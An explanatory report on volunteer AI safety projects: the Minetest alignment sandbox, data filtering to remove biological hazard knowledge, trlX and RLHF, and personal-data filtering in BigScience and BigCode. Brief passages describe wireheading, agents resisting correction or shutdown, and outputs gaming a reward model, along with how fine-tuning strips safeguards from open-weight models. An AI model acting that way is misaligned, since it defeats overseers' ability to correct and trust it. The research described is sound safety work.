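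The software took longer to appear. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) packaged the search method, an earlier version of VINC-S and ordinary probes for other researchers to use. Some of its 17 contributors were independent, and the others came from EleutherAI, several universities, Microsoft and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. They submitted the package to a journal in December 2023, and the journal published it in October 2025. By then the code was under the name of another group, Cadenza Labs, though EleutherAI's Discord server remained the place to discuss it. The research was therefore delivered at EleutherAI, but the upkeep of the code is better described as transferred.

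### The Minetest sandbox

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Textbooks usually draw the agent and the environment that supplies the rewards as two separate boxes, but a real system is part of the world it acts on, and so is whatever computes its reward. A capable agent might therefore learn to seize the reward signal instead of doing the task, a failure known as wireheading. Huebner worried that an agent could interfere in the same way with any other mechanism for correcting it.

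The alignment-minetest project aimed to study such failures in Minetest, an open-source game engine much like Minecraft. Pantyhose-X (2023) copied an outline of the project into its issue tracker, in *For more people to learn about the EleutherAI/minetest project*. The outline lists AI_WAIFU, Huebner's username, as the main contact and five other people as helpers. It also lists a prototype, a set of candidate alignment tests and a roadmap as due by December 2022. The exploratory phase probably needed no large computers, because it was mostly conventional programming. Pantyhose-X wanted the outline at the top of the project's front page so that more people would learn about the project, but the issue was still open and had no replies when a copy was saved.

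Huebner and four colleagues released the environment, Minetester, on July 8, 2023, about seven months after the outline's target date. They had modified Minetest so that a program could play it, receive rewards and stay synchronized with the server, and had added an interface in Python, the usual language for AI research. EleutherAI preferred Minetest to Minecraft because Minecraft is closed-source and existing research tools for it relied on a framework that had not been updated in five years.

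The team's first agent learned to break wood. A standard learning algorithm failed at first because an agent acting at random almost never breaks a tree. The team made the task easier by keeping the digging action always on, limiting the agent's movements, and giving extra rewards for jumping, having a tree in view and standing near one. Then they tried to work out how the trained agent found trees. When they mirrored an image, the agent turned the opposite way. It still turned towards trees at night, when trees are brighter than their surroundings, so it was not relying on brightness alone. They found one unit in the network's second layer and another in its third that seemed to detect trees, but they could not fully explain how the network worked and saw diminishing returns from looking further.

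This work was preparation and did not yet test alignment. Before members could study the failures that had motivated the project, the team had to move to a newer standard interface, support several agents at once, record human players, and train agents that build a model of their world. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* still describes the work as in its early stages, with a long-term goal of demonstrating that ordinary agents may resist correction or shutdown and then finding ways to prevent it. The notebook that accompanied the July 2023 release has not changed since the day before the announcement, according to *minetest-interpretabilty-notebook* on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. No title in EleutherAI's list of papers from the years since mentions Minetest.

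This report therefore counts the environment as delivered and the alignment experiments as dropped, unless results turn up elsewhere. Craftium, another Minetest framework for AI research, appeared on GitHub in June 2024. According to Ecosyste.ms, it supports several agents and uses the newer interface, two of the features the EleutherAI team had wanted. But the projects have no known link, and Craftium is a general research tool, so there is no clear sign that the alignment work moved there.

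The project met Huebner's conditions well, with a keen leader, little apparent risk and a neglected subject. But it needed lengthy, ordinary software engineering before anyone could run an interesting experiment. A volunteer could get a result much sooner by using probes and lenses on an existing model. The team also noted that Minecraft agents controlled by large language models had appeared in the meantime, which may have made a slow effort to train agents from scratch less attractive.

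### The ideas without a project

Huebner wanted people to build proposed alignment schemes even when they knew a scheme would eventually fail, because some problems appear only in practice. He named no project or leader for this. Some of this work was done, but nobody organized it as part of such an effort. The closest work took place elsewhere in the EleutherAI network, especially at CarperAI. A month before Huebner's post, Curt Tigges had shown on EleutherAI's blog how to look inside models trained with CarperAI's tools. The VINC-S experiments also fit Huebner's description, since they tested a plausible scheme and exposed its weaknesses.

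In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its confidence between them as evidence comes in. Many of the reassuring results about this process assume that the set contains the truth. The theory of misspecified models covers cases where it doesn't, which include practically every real system. These systems often work anyway, and Huebner wanted to know why, and how to fix them when they don't. EleutherAI has published theoretical papers on how neural networks learn, but none of the titles in its list mentions this problem.

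Verifiable computation is a set of methods for proving what a computer did. A developer could use it to prove to an inspector that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without handing over the model. Huebner hoped that better methods would help establish theoretical limits on what a system could do. The closest known follow-up is an October 2024 post by Irina Bejan and Huebner, which EleutherAI lists as *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*. Checking a company's data from outside is a related problem, but it doesn't require proving what a computer did.

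Both ideas count as dropped, though the word is a little harsh because Huebner had described them as directions worth studying, in an incomplete list, and had invited collaborators. They are also the hardest items for a newcomer, who would need to know statistics or cryptography well before making any progress.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge

EleutherAI left most objectionable text in the Pile in its early work, but its main safety study of 2025 took a different approach. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) removed text before training so that models would not learn about certain biological dangers. The work focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. A company that keeps its model private can block dangerous requests, but somebody can undo an open model's usual safeguards with a few hundred steps of further training. Retraining a model to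 comply with more requests does not give it facts it never learned.

Their filter first searches for about 6,000 terms typical of the unwanted subject. Roughly nine documents in ten contain fewer than two of these terms and pass immediately. A small classifier, a model trained to sort documents, checks the rest and removes those it rates too risky. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as one of the Pythia models, varying only whether and how strictly they filtered the data. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the main training set.

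O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless questions that overlap with dangerous biology. Without a list of answers to choose from, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering left their general knowledge roughly the same. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from relevant scientific papers. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models had improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards did. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity when it begins to deal with a forbidden subject, soon failed even when the extra training used ordinary encyclopedia articles.

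Filtering offers little protection when the prompt or a search tool supplies the missing information, because a filtered model can then use it nearly as well as an unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helps in that case, but none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. EleutherAI's own summary, *Deep Ignorance*, also acknowledges that someone with enough good data could eventually teach a filtered model what it lacks. The main hope is to stop people who have little data. The results come from fairly small models and questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, so they do not establish how much filtering would hinder a real attacker with a much stronger model.

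Gao and colleagues may still have been partly right in 2021. O'Brien and colleagues discuss why filtering seems to work for biological dangers but not for toxic language. One plausible reason is that dangerous biology depends on specific facts, whereas a model can build an insult from ordinary words. If so, the argument for leaving racist text in the Pile is stronger than the argument for leaving in everything objectionable.

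EleutherAI worked on this project with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford, which also set it apart from the projects of 2020. CoreWeave donated the processors on which the team developed the filters, and a full filtering run took 80 high-end processors a day and a half. Kyle O'Brien, who led the study with Stephen Casper, was partly supported by a fellowship and had earlier contributed to the latent-knowledge software. Like several EleutherAI members before him, O'Brien is now building his own lab, Geodesic Research, for safety studies that need a lot of computing power.

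*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, a call from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites the study and invites proposals for work it left unfinished, on filters that can find hazardous text in very large datasets without removing too much harmless science. EleutherAI now runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. It lists the accelerator among its programs for the wider community, without naming any projects or results so far.

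### A summer program for newcomers

EleutherAI still needed useful work for beginners. In August 2025 it held its first Summer of Open AI Research, in which experienced researchers supervised people who often had no research background. The idea came from a conversation in the server's off-topic channel. The organizers had little time and no budget, and they expected about 100 applications but received more than 500.

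EleutherAI published a retrospective on May 18, 2026, with unusually clear completion figures for volunteer work. The organizers accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week. The other ten ran to the end with 99 people still active, or 70% of those accepted. The organizers thought this retention rate was surprisingly good and expected a lower one the next year. Some participants kept working for months after the projects ended. At least four papers got into conference workshops, and other projects produced a Python package or a website.

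A short program avoids some of the trouble that Minetest had. It has a fixed end, and a mentor decides what to attempt and puts the pieces together, which is the integration that Benkler considered essential. But few of the published results concern safety. Of the four workshop papers, one describes a safeguard against false statements by language models, and the others are about piano music, audio compression and how well models understand space in images.

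The 2026 edition of EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* lasts five weeks and has a separate category for safety. EleutherAI lists the expected hours, preparation and deliverables for each project. One safety project looks for a theory of how hidden signals in a conversation can shift a model's preferences later on. Its leader has planned for participants to publish benchmarks and experimental results instead if the theory does not work out. Three participants in the program have already written a research note testing whether a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words gives stable descriptions when the tool is retrained or the text is rephrased.

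## CarperAI and the parallel efforts to train on human feedback

By early 2023 at least five open projects had code for training a language model on human feedback. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make models that follow instructions, but they kept those models private or sold access to them. The open projects wanted to reproduce the method, and most wrote their own software for it. The most ambitious attempt came out of EleutherAI.

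### A fork that became a lab

Louis Castricato first tried training on human feedback in 2021, when he wanted models that could critique and revise text. He described what followed in Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, an early 2024 podcast with the researcher Nathan Lambert. Almost no software existed for the job. Leandro von Werra had started a library called TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), but Castricato found it buggy and apparently abandoned. He and Alex Havrilla made a fork, a separate copy of the code, to train across many processors. They planned to merge their work back into TRL, but then decided that engineers at companies and labs needed a complete rewrite. The rewrite became trlX, and they founded CarperAI around it.

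CarperAI grew out of a volunteer community, but a company was soon paying for much of its work. Accounts of who owned it differ. In October 2022 Phang and colleagues described it as a lab within EleutherAI, while Habib, in *Humanloop partners with Stability AI to build the first open-source InstructGPT*, called it a subsidiary of Stability AI. Castricato's account fits both descriptions, since he says CarperAI began on EleutherAI's computers and joined Stability shortly afterwards. Stability could afford to support the lab, having announced $101 million in funding that October, according to TechTarget's *AI groups work to tune, release large language models*. According to Lambert, CarperAI had at least five full-time employees, who also did confidential work for private clients.

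### The promised model

In October 2022, a week after releasing trlX, CarperAI announced that it would publish a large language model trained to follow instructions. The model would be "chinchilla-optimal", meaning its developers would balance its size against the amount of training text to make the best use of their computing power. Habib, whose company Humanloop was a partner, said it would have 70 billion parameters, three and a half times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B. He also said the partners would train it from scratch on Stability's supercomputer.

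EleutherAI and a startup called Multi were to train the base model, Scale AI and Humanloop were to help collect the human feedback, and Hugging Face was to host the result. These jobs depended on one another, even though the division looks like the modular work that Benkler thought suited to peer production. People can't rank a model's answers until the model exists, so a delay in training the base model, the first and most expensive step, would hold up everyone else.

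### How trlX worked

trlX handled the last stage of RLHF. The user supplied a language model, some prompts and a reward function, which can be any program that turns a piece of text into a number. In ordinary RLHF this is a reward model that has learned from people's rankings. CarperAI had separate libraries for collecting those judgments and for training reward models. An example in CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the library's front page, simply counts how often the model writes "cats".

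The main training method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward function scores each answer.
3. An unchanged copy of the original model calculates how likely it would have been to write the same words. The software turns the difference between the two models into a penalty.
4. PPO adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more likely, but limits how far they can move at once.

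The quantity that training tries to raise is

reward = score − λ × divergence

where the divergence measures how far the model has moved from the original, and λ sets how much that matters. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* explains that without the penalty a model may produce gibberish that fools the reward model. To take invented numbers, suppose λ is 0.1. A sensible answer with a score of 3 and a divergence of 5 earns 2.5. Gibberish with a score of 4 and a divergence of 30 earns only 1.

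trlX also offered implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns from a fixed collection of texts that already have scores. The model doesn't need to write new answers during training, and this saves a lot of computing. Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *trlX*, found that training of this kind performed about as well as methods like PPO and was easier to run. They tested the library on two well-known tasks with public preference data, and their models beat the baselines about as often as the models in the original research had.

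The hard part was training large models. In PPO training, a model alternates between generating text and learning, and its weights change after every round. Castricato said that CarperAI used different software for the two jobs and never found a very effective way to pass the new weights from one to the other. Training a model of around 70 to 100 billion parameters typically took about 100 GPUs. At one point, he recalled, about 80% of the processing time went to overhead on the CPUs that coordinate the work.

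### What CarperAI delivered

There is no sign that the partners ever released the 70-billion-parameter model. The closest release was StableVicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot that Stability AI released in April 2023. Duy Phung, who worked for both CarperAI and Stability, trained it with trlX. He started from Vicuna, a chatbot that another group had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA.

Stability called StableVicuna the first large-scale open-source chatbot trained with RLHF. But the download contained only the differences from LLaMA's weights, so users had to apply to Meta for the rest. CarperAI had promised a model that startups could build on, but StableVicuna's terms ruled out commercial use, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI's new open-source chatbot uses ChatGPT's special sauce*. Dingemanse (2023), who surveyed the first open models of this type, argued that openness comes in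 degrees, and StableVicuna is an example.

CarperAI therefore substituted a much smaller model for the large one it had promised, and carried out the RLHF stage on someone else's base model. None of the partners is known to have explained the change. One likely reason is the difficulty of engineering at large sizes, and LLaMA had made it less urgent to train a base model from scratch. Stability's plans had also become more modest. In April 2023 it released base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and said that versions with 15 and 30 billion were on the way (Willison, 2023). Meta came closest to what CarperAI had promised when it released Llama 2 in July 2023, with a 70-billion-parameter chat version trained using RLHF.

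CarperAI delivered trlX, but maintenance of the library soon ended. Interest had jumped when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, though much of it came from bloggers who wanted help with tiny models. The team had designed trlX for companies with engineers and perhaps a thousand processors. Castricato left in the summer of 2023 to return to EleutherAI, saying he missed being an engineer. He later co-founded SynthLabs, which sells alignment tools to businesses.

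trlX's code last changed on January 8, 2024, a month after a major conference published the paper about it. Ecosyste.ms lists 57 committers, but six accounts made more than two-thirds of the 337 commits. In a later twelve-month period, users opened seven issues, none of which had a reply when Ecosyste.ms last checked. They also sent one pull request, which nobody merged. Over 200 people bookmarked the project in the same period, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the inactivity.

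### The other tools

*RL4LMs*, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was a research library for comparing training methods and reward functions. Its developers ran more than 2,000 experiments on seven language tasks, including translation and summarization. Open Assistant, whose volunteers were also writing and ranking conversations, had its own code for training reward models. When a user asked for that code in robinsongh381's *Train Code*, a volunteer linked to it, but the link later stopped working, perhaps because someone had moved the folder. BestHub's *Open-Source ChatGPT Training* includes a fifth project, by the independent programmer Phil Wang, alongside trlX and Open Assistant.

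| Tool | Started | Maintainers | Main purpose | Shared code, data or people | Last known activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 2020 | Von Werra, later a team at Hugging Face | General fine-tuning | Parent of trlX | Active in 2026 |
| RL4LMs | August 2022 | Ai2 researchers | Comparing methods | Adapted a general reinforcement learning library | March 2024 |
| trlX | October 2022 | CarperAI | Large models on many processors | Began as a fork of TRL | January 2024 |
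| Open Assistant's training code | Late 2022 | LAION volunteers | Building one assistant | Its conversations helped train StableVicuna | Autumn 2023 |

The dates for RL4LMs come from Ecosyste.ms. As of April 2026, another software index, pt-edge, listed no later change. For Open Assistant, the table gives the date of the last new issues on its tracker.

### Waste, competition or insurance

Some of the effort was wasted. Castricato and Havrilla never carried out their planned merge, so TRL's users did not get the work on large models that way. Several groups then struggled separately with PPO, shortly before many people stopped needing it. In 2023 researchers introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Castricato came to think PPO made little sense for hobbyists, because DPO got them most of the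 way on a single consumer graphics card. trlX's front page still lists only PPO and ILQL.

The groups duplicated code more than data, which was harder to get. Hugging Face estimated that a typical reward model needed about 50,000 labeled preferences, probably more than a university lab could afford. Open Assistant gave Stability early access to its conversations, and StableVicuna came out less than two weeks after the public release that Stanley (2023) described. People also cooperated across projects. In December 2022 von Werra, Castricato, Havrilla and Lambert wrote Hugging Face's guide to RLHF together, including a comparison of TRL, trlX and RL4LMs.

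It is harder to show that competition improved the tools. TRL had looked abandoned, yet Hugging Face was describing it as active two months after trlX appeared. trlX may have encouraged the revival, but ChatGPT succeeded in the same period and seems at least as likely a cause. Castricato did think that hardly anyone in the open community would have used ILQL if his team hadn't included it in trlX.

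The parallel efforts are best described as insurance, because the project that looked safer at first did not last. In late 2022 that was trlX, which had paid staff, a company's supercomputer and support for larger models, but TRL survived instead. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reported 3 million downloads a month and more than 75 training methods, and compared TRL with eight other current tools, which did not include trlX or RL4LMs. Hugging Face kept maintaining TRL, and TRL's developers expected the field to keep changing. They deliberately duplicate code because two nearly identical methods may need to develop differently later.

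The parallel efforts provided a backup only for the software. When the 70-billion-parameter model did not appear, no other volunteer group had a model of that size to replace it. A few capable people can write a second library in some months, but training a second large model would have required another supercomputer.

### Safety work or product work

CarperAI presented RLHF as safety work. It called the method "an essential step in making LLMs useful and safe" for the public, and said it dramatically reduced risks such as misinformation and social bias. On that view, anyone who made RLHF easier to use was also making models safer.

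*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF more broadly, as a technical and storytelling tool for deploying machine learning systems, which makes safety one use among several. LAION similarly wrote in its overview of Open Assistant that the main goal of using RLHF was a chatbot that could answer questions and follow instructions better. CarperAI's announcement also supports this reading, since it cited OpenAI's finding that people preferred an RLHF model's answers to those of a model a hundred times larger. That finding shows a large gain in usefulness but provides little evidence about harm.

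The disagreement depends partly on what people reward. The same trlX code could train a model to refuse dangerous requests or to write about cats. StableVicuna's reward model was trained on about 517,000 preferences. Roughly 31% came from an Anthropic dataset that covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the share concerned with harm was smaller. Most of the others were rankings of answers to questions on subjects from cooking to philosophy. Stability's announcement showed the chatbot doing arithmetic, writing code and correcting grammar, but described no test for harmful answers.

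Good safety data would not have been enough either. Castricato said he had often heard of newcomers adding a "safety" dataset to their training without looking at what was in it. In his own experiments, he removed a random tenth of a preference dataset and retrained the model. Its behavior changed, but he could hardly ever tell which of the missing examples was responsible. He also found that companies use "alignment" differently from researchers, to mean that a model serves their business objectives and won't cause legal trouble or a public relations disaster.

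CarperAI's stated aim makes trlX part of safety work, but the group's main contribution was a general training tool. The tool's safety benefit depended on the people who chose the rewards and tested the finished model, and there is little evidence that anyone measured that benefit for StableVicuna.

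## BigScience and BigCode: working groups and the removal of personal data

EleutherAI's members mostly did the safety work that interested them, while BigScience wrote down its safety tasks in advance and assigned them to named groups. One task was to remove personal data from the text used to train BLOOM. Papers, code and working documents record this work from the first promise to a filter that a successor project was still using in 2024.

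### Thirty groups and one supercomputer

BigScience grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and two people from the organizations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 graphics processors. They wanted to train a model of about 100 billion parameters in the open. In their request for computing time, they named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that if training a multilingual model had been the only goal, the project would have needed far fewer people, only some of the modeling groups, the engineers and a team to filter an existing web dataset. Many of the other groups existed because of the project's values.

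BigScience's organizers began with 10 proposed groups and invited participants to start more, for a total of 30. Some worked on the model's design, carbon footprint or license, while others wrote an ethical charter or tested for bias. In a shared document, BigScience gave each group a scope, a member list and one or more chairs. People joined a group by adding their names to its list. The organizers wanted researchers and people with professional knowledge of the project's social side, and warned beginners that they offered no mentoring.

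Joining took a few seconds, so the number of members is a poor measure of how many people were working. To allow for inactive members, the organizers required a group's chairs to produce at least "a bare-bone version of the task" themselves if nobody else was active. The document's example for the dataset groups was gathering text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Wolf and the other organizers could also ask a chair to step down for not putting in enough effort.

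This rule was a sensible answer to EleutherAI's problem of volunteers drifting away, because it made somebody responsible for having a result by the deadline. But it set a low standard, so it suited datasets better than privacy filters. A model can still be trained on a bare-bones dataset, while a filter that basic may leave most of the personal data in place.

Akiki and colleagues could trace contributions from 365 of the more than 1,200 people who registered, or about 30%. Most of the 24 who answered the closing survey had joined voluntarily and were not explicitly paid to take part. They rated communication within their own groups very highly and communication between groups a lot lower. This may be partly because participants had access only to the chat channels of groups they had joined, although the chairs held a joint call every two weeks. Respondents also said that latecomers struggled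 to navigate the many channels and groups, and they wanted more steering and more funding. The response rate of about 2% is too low to establish how common these complaints were, but respondents were mostly pleased with the project, so the complaints are unlikely to reflect general discontent.

BigScience never became a legal entity. The organizers thought setting one up would take too long and volunteers employed in industry could join an informal project more easily. As a result, the project could not pay contributors or cover expenses other than computing.

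### The privacy group's promise

The privacy group's written scope was unusually concrete. Besides studying the law, ethics and technology of privacy, the group would run a hackathon on personal data and then remove such data from the final training text. It had five chairs and listed about fifty members. The data tooling group, which built the software for preparing the text, was also supposed to detect and remove personal data automatically. Some people belonged to both groups, but the document did not specify which group had to deliver the filter.

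The privacy group began by comparing privacy laws around the world to find what they had in common, as members describe in *Introduction*, an undated post about this work and its results. They used the comparison to define personal information and sort it by sensitivity, and they drew up initial rules for detecting and removing it.

The hackathon came next, and Ecosyste.ms' *pii_processing* dates its code repository to October 2021. AISC, the community that ran the event, divided the work by language and type of data, and asked volunteers to put their names beside the detection rules they wanted to write. This was modular work in Benkler's sense. But a copy of the event's front page lists 12 languages and names a lead for only one, Mandarin. It also describes the labeling of example texts as "partially completed". The page may have been out of date, since it still had placeholders for the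 other leads and the list of contributors. Two of the languages, Farsi and Russian, do not appear in the finished training data.

### How muliwai worked

The group's main product was muliwai, a software library meant to clean ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes both the library and the dataset. It credits 12 people, working under Huu Nguyen of the company Ontocord, with the privacy work that led to muliwai.

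Names were the hard part. An email address has a recognizable shape in any language, but a name may look like any other word. In Spanish, for example, *rosa* means "pink" and *lima* means "lime", so software could easily miss the person and the city in the invented sentence "Rosa llamó desde Lima" (Rosa called from Lima). Muliwai used translation to get a second opinion:

1. A language model tags the words in the original sentence that seem to be names. It might tag "Rosa" but be unsure about "Lima".
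2. A translation model turns the sentence into another language, such as English. Muliwai checks whether the tags survive the translation and raises or lowers its confidence in each one.
3. A tagger searches the English sentence for names. Here it finds both "Rosa" and "Lima".
4. The translation model turns the English sentence back into Spanish.
5. Muliwai matches this new Spanish sentence to the original to work out which of the original words the English tags refer to.

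The library could then replace the tagged words. It also had written rules for ages, dates, street addresses, phone numbers and government identifiers such as license plates. Some of these rules also used the surrounding words to avoid false matches.

In principle, muliwai worked in more than 100 languages. Ontocord's *Muliwai*, the library's front page, lists 14 that its developers had tested, including every non-English language in the part of ROOTS taken from a general web crawl. Limited language coverage therefore probably does not explain why the library was not useful there.

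BigScience did not use muliwai. Laurençon and colleagues give three reasons: the amount of data, the unknown effect on the text as training material, and the limited time before the project had to use its computing allocation. The first is plausible, since muliwai had to tag and translate each sentence twice, and translation is slow. The second matters because wrong tags damage the text, and if the software often mistook ordinary words for names, BLOOM would have learned from many damaged sentences. The team could have tested this by training small models on text with and without the treatment, but that also takes time, so the deadline was probably the most important reason.

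The decision looks right on the available evidence. Ontocord still warns that muliwai is for experiments only and is not ready for production use.

### The patterns that replaced it

Instead of muliwai, BigScience used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. A simple one for email addresses matches some characters, an @ sign, more characters, a dot and an ending such as "com". A computer can check such patterns quickly, and a programmer can see exactly what they will match.

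The filter replaced four kinds of text:

- email addresses
- social media handles
- IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet
- long numbers and codes, such as phone numbers and credit card numbers

It had no rule for names, and the list omits ages and street addresses, which muliwai could detect. Laurençon and colleagues call the removal of personal data "far from exhaustive".

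Margaret Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni led this final effort with help from Tristan Thrush, and Lucile Saulnier scaled it up to the full data. All four worked at Hugging Face. Akiki and colleagues describe in general terms how the company assigned its own staff when a deadline was close, and this is a clear case. As under the chairs' fallback rule, the result was a bare-bones version delivered on time. But the organizers wrote that rule for inactive groups, whereas this group had been busy with a tool that was too ambitious for the time available.

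The filter also seems to have covered less than half of the data. Laurençon and colleagues describe it only for OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web text that supplied 38% of ROOTS. Participants chose the sources of the other 62%, which included existing datasets, selected websites and computer code. The paper lists the cleaning functions for that part and describes the list as exhaustive. These functions remove things such as leftover web page code, repeated lines and very short documents, but none removes personal data.

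Some of those datasets may have been clean already, and books or parliamentary records pose less privacy risk than a random web page. But the 62% also included about 175 gigabytes of code, much of it from GitHub. When BigScience's successor later ran similar patterns over GitHub code, it found email addresses, IP addresses or secret keys in about 8% of the Python files. Unless the code was cleaned in a step not described in the paper, BLOOM's training data probably contained many such addresses and keys.

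BigScience did remove duplicate text, a privacy measure that EleutherAI had skipped for GPT-NeoX-20B. The team found that duplicates made up about a fifth of the text on average in OSCAR's longer documents, so this was a substantial change. Removing duplicates helps a person whose address appears on fifty copied pages more than one whose address appears once.

For OSCAR, another task therefore replaced the one the privacy group had promised. For the rest of ROOTS, the promised task counts as dropped unless evidence of another filter turns up.

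### Searching the finished data

A year later, members of the project built a public search engine for ROOTS. In *The ROOTS Search Tool*, Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) write that early experiments had found that many documents with personal data came from OSCAR. This is probably why BigScience used its filter there. They confirm that the project ran the filter on OSCAR before training BLOOM, but add that the stored dataset still contains the unredacted text.

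A public search engine over unredacted text could have made the problem much worse by letting anyone look up strangers. Piktus and colleagues therefore run an improved version of BigScience's filter on every result before showing it and mark where it removed something, which they illustrate with a search for "gmail.com". The tool shows passages of at most 128 words to make the whole dataset hard to reassemble. People can still search for their own names, which the filter does not hide, and report results that infringe their privacy.

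A person can find their details in ROOTS and report them, but no one has a clear duty to delete them, because the arrangements for governing the data ended with BigScience. Piktus and colleagues say the reports could help a future project honor removal requests if it takes up the same data and agreements, but for now they mainly intend the reports for research. Even if someone did delete the details, BLOOM would still have been trained on the original data.

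Work on muliwai continued outside BigScience. In *Introduction*, members of the privacy group write that their plan for an open privacy framework had become too large for BigScience and had to continue as a separate project. They recruited privacy specialists from industry and began to write a common standard so that different programs for finding personal data could work together in any language. Nguyen and at least eight others who had worked on muliwai joined, and Ontocord's library is now used to try out ideas for such a framework. Muliwai is therefore a transferred task, but the new project has a specification and experimental code and is not yet close to a filter that someone could run on a large dataset.

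### BigCode repeats the task on code

In September 2022, Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow announced BigCode, a project to build models that write computer code. It adopted much of BigScience's approach, including open working groups. The main difference was a steering committee, led by Harm de Vries of ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, that could settle disputes. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries et al., 2023) puts the companies' contribution at the equivalent of six full-time employees and estimates that volunteers gave at least as many hours in total. By May 2023 the project had 675 participants.

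BigCode trained its models mainly on The Stack, 6.4 terabytes of code that programmers had published on GitHub under permissive licenses. Personal data in code is partly a security problem, because programmers sometimes leave passwords or secret keys for paid services in their files by mistake, and a model trained on those files could reveal them to strangers.

BigCode's first attempt to remove personal data relied on volunteers and patterns, much as BigScience's had. *SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that twelve members labeled the personal data in 400 files, and one member then reviewed all the labels. Of the 15 people credited with this work, five had also worked on muliwai. The team wrote patterns for emails and IP addresses and adapted an existing tool to find keys. It left names, usernames and passwords for later. BigCode released its first model, SantaCoder,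 in December 2022 with this limited filter.

The team used the labeled files to measure how well the filter worked, and no such measurement was published for ROOTS. For emails, precision (the share of flagged items that really were personal data) and recall (the share of real items that the filter found) were both above 90%. For keys, precision was nearly 80%, but the filter found only a little over half of them.

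### Paying for labels

For its next model, StarCoder, BigCode wanted a filter that could also find names and passwords. Hughes and colleagues write that neither pattern matching nor the commercial products they tried were good enough. They decided to train their own detector, which needed far more labeled examples than a dozen volunteers could produce.

Hugging Face paid $39,000 to workers on Toloka, an online platform for small paid tasks, which waived its fees. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) reports that 1,399 people in 35 countries labeled personal data in 12,000 files of about 50 lines each. They found 22,950 items, at about $1.70 per item. The average worker spent 3.1 hours and earned about $27. BigCode set the rate at $7.30 an hour and limited the work to countries where that bought at least as much as the highest state minimum wage did in the US.

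The BigCode team checked 300 files by hand and found that the paid workers had caught 99% of the emails but only 53% of the account numbers and similar identifiers. About half of the identifiers they did mark were wrong, so BigCode dropped that category.

The detector was a small language model with about 125 million parameters. The team trained it first on code, and then to label each word as part of a name, an email address, a key and so on. Because there were few examples of keys and passwords, the team trained two other models on the 400 files that volunteers had labeled, and used them to label 18,000 more. Training the detector on these automatic labels before the labels from paid workers improved its results for nearly every type of data.

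Li and colleagues tested the finished detector and the older patterns on 4,000 files that the detector had not seen in training.

| Type of data | Patterns: precision | Patterns: recall | Detector: precision | Detector: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 96% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| IP addresses | 71% | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Secret keys | 4% | 49% | 62% | 81% |
| Names | No pattern | No pattern | 86% | 97% |
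| Passwords | No pattern | No pattern | 71% | 96% |
| Usernames | No pattern | No pattern | 52% | 75% |

The detector was barely better than the patterns at finding email addresses, partly because the team had used the newly labeled test files to find and fix mistakes in the email pattern. The detector was most valuable for names and passwords, which the patterns did not cover.

BigCode's small first test made the old tool look far more precise at detecting keys than it was. On the volunteers' 400 files, most of the keys it flagged were real. On the larger set, 96% were false alarms, many of them in programming languages that the first test had barely covered.

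BigCode did not use the detector for usernames, because it was wrong about as often as it was right. In GitHub discussions, the team replaced participants' usernames with numbers. The team ignored names without a space, so a first name on its own would stay in the data. It also added checks to reduce false positives for keys.

BigCode ran its detector, StarPII, over 815 gigabytes of training data in 800 hours of processor time. Training the main StarCoder model took about 320,000 hours on the same type of processor, so running the detector added about a quarter of one percent to the processor time. BigCode published StarPII but gave researchers access to the labeled files only on request, because a list of 22,950 names, passwords and keys is a privacy risk.

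BigCode reused its detector, StarPII, unchanged in its next dataset. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, its 2024 paper on the successor models, describes running StarPII on code, discussions and documentation. The paper also reports that the team removed only email addresses from scientific papers and ran no privacy filter on Wikipedia.

### Letting programmers opt out

BigCode also let programmers have their code removed from its dataset. In November 2022 it released Am I in The Stack, a web page where anyone could enter a GitHub username and see which of that person's projects were included. The owner could then request removal in two clicks. The request went through GitHub, so BigCode could automatically check that it came from the right account. Removal applied to future versions of the dataset and did not affect models BigCode had already trained.

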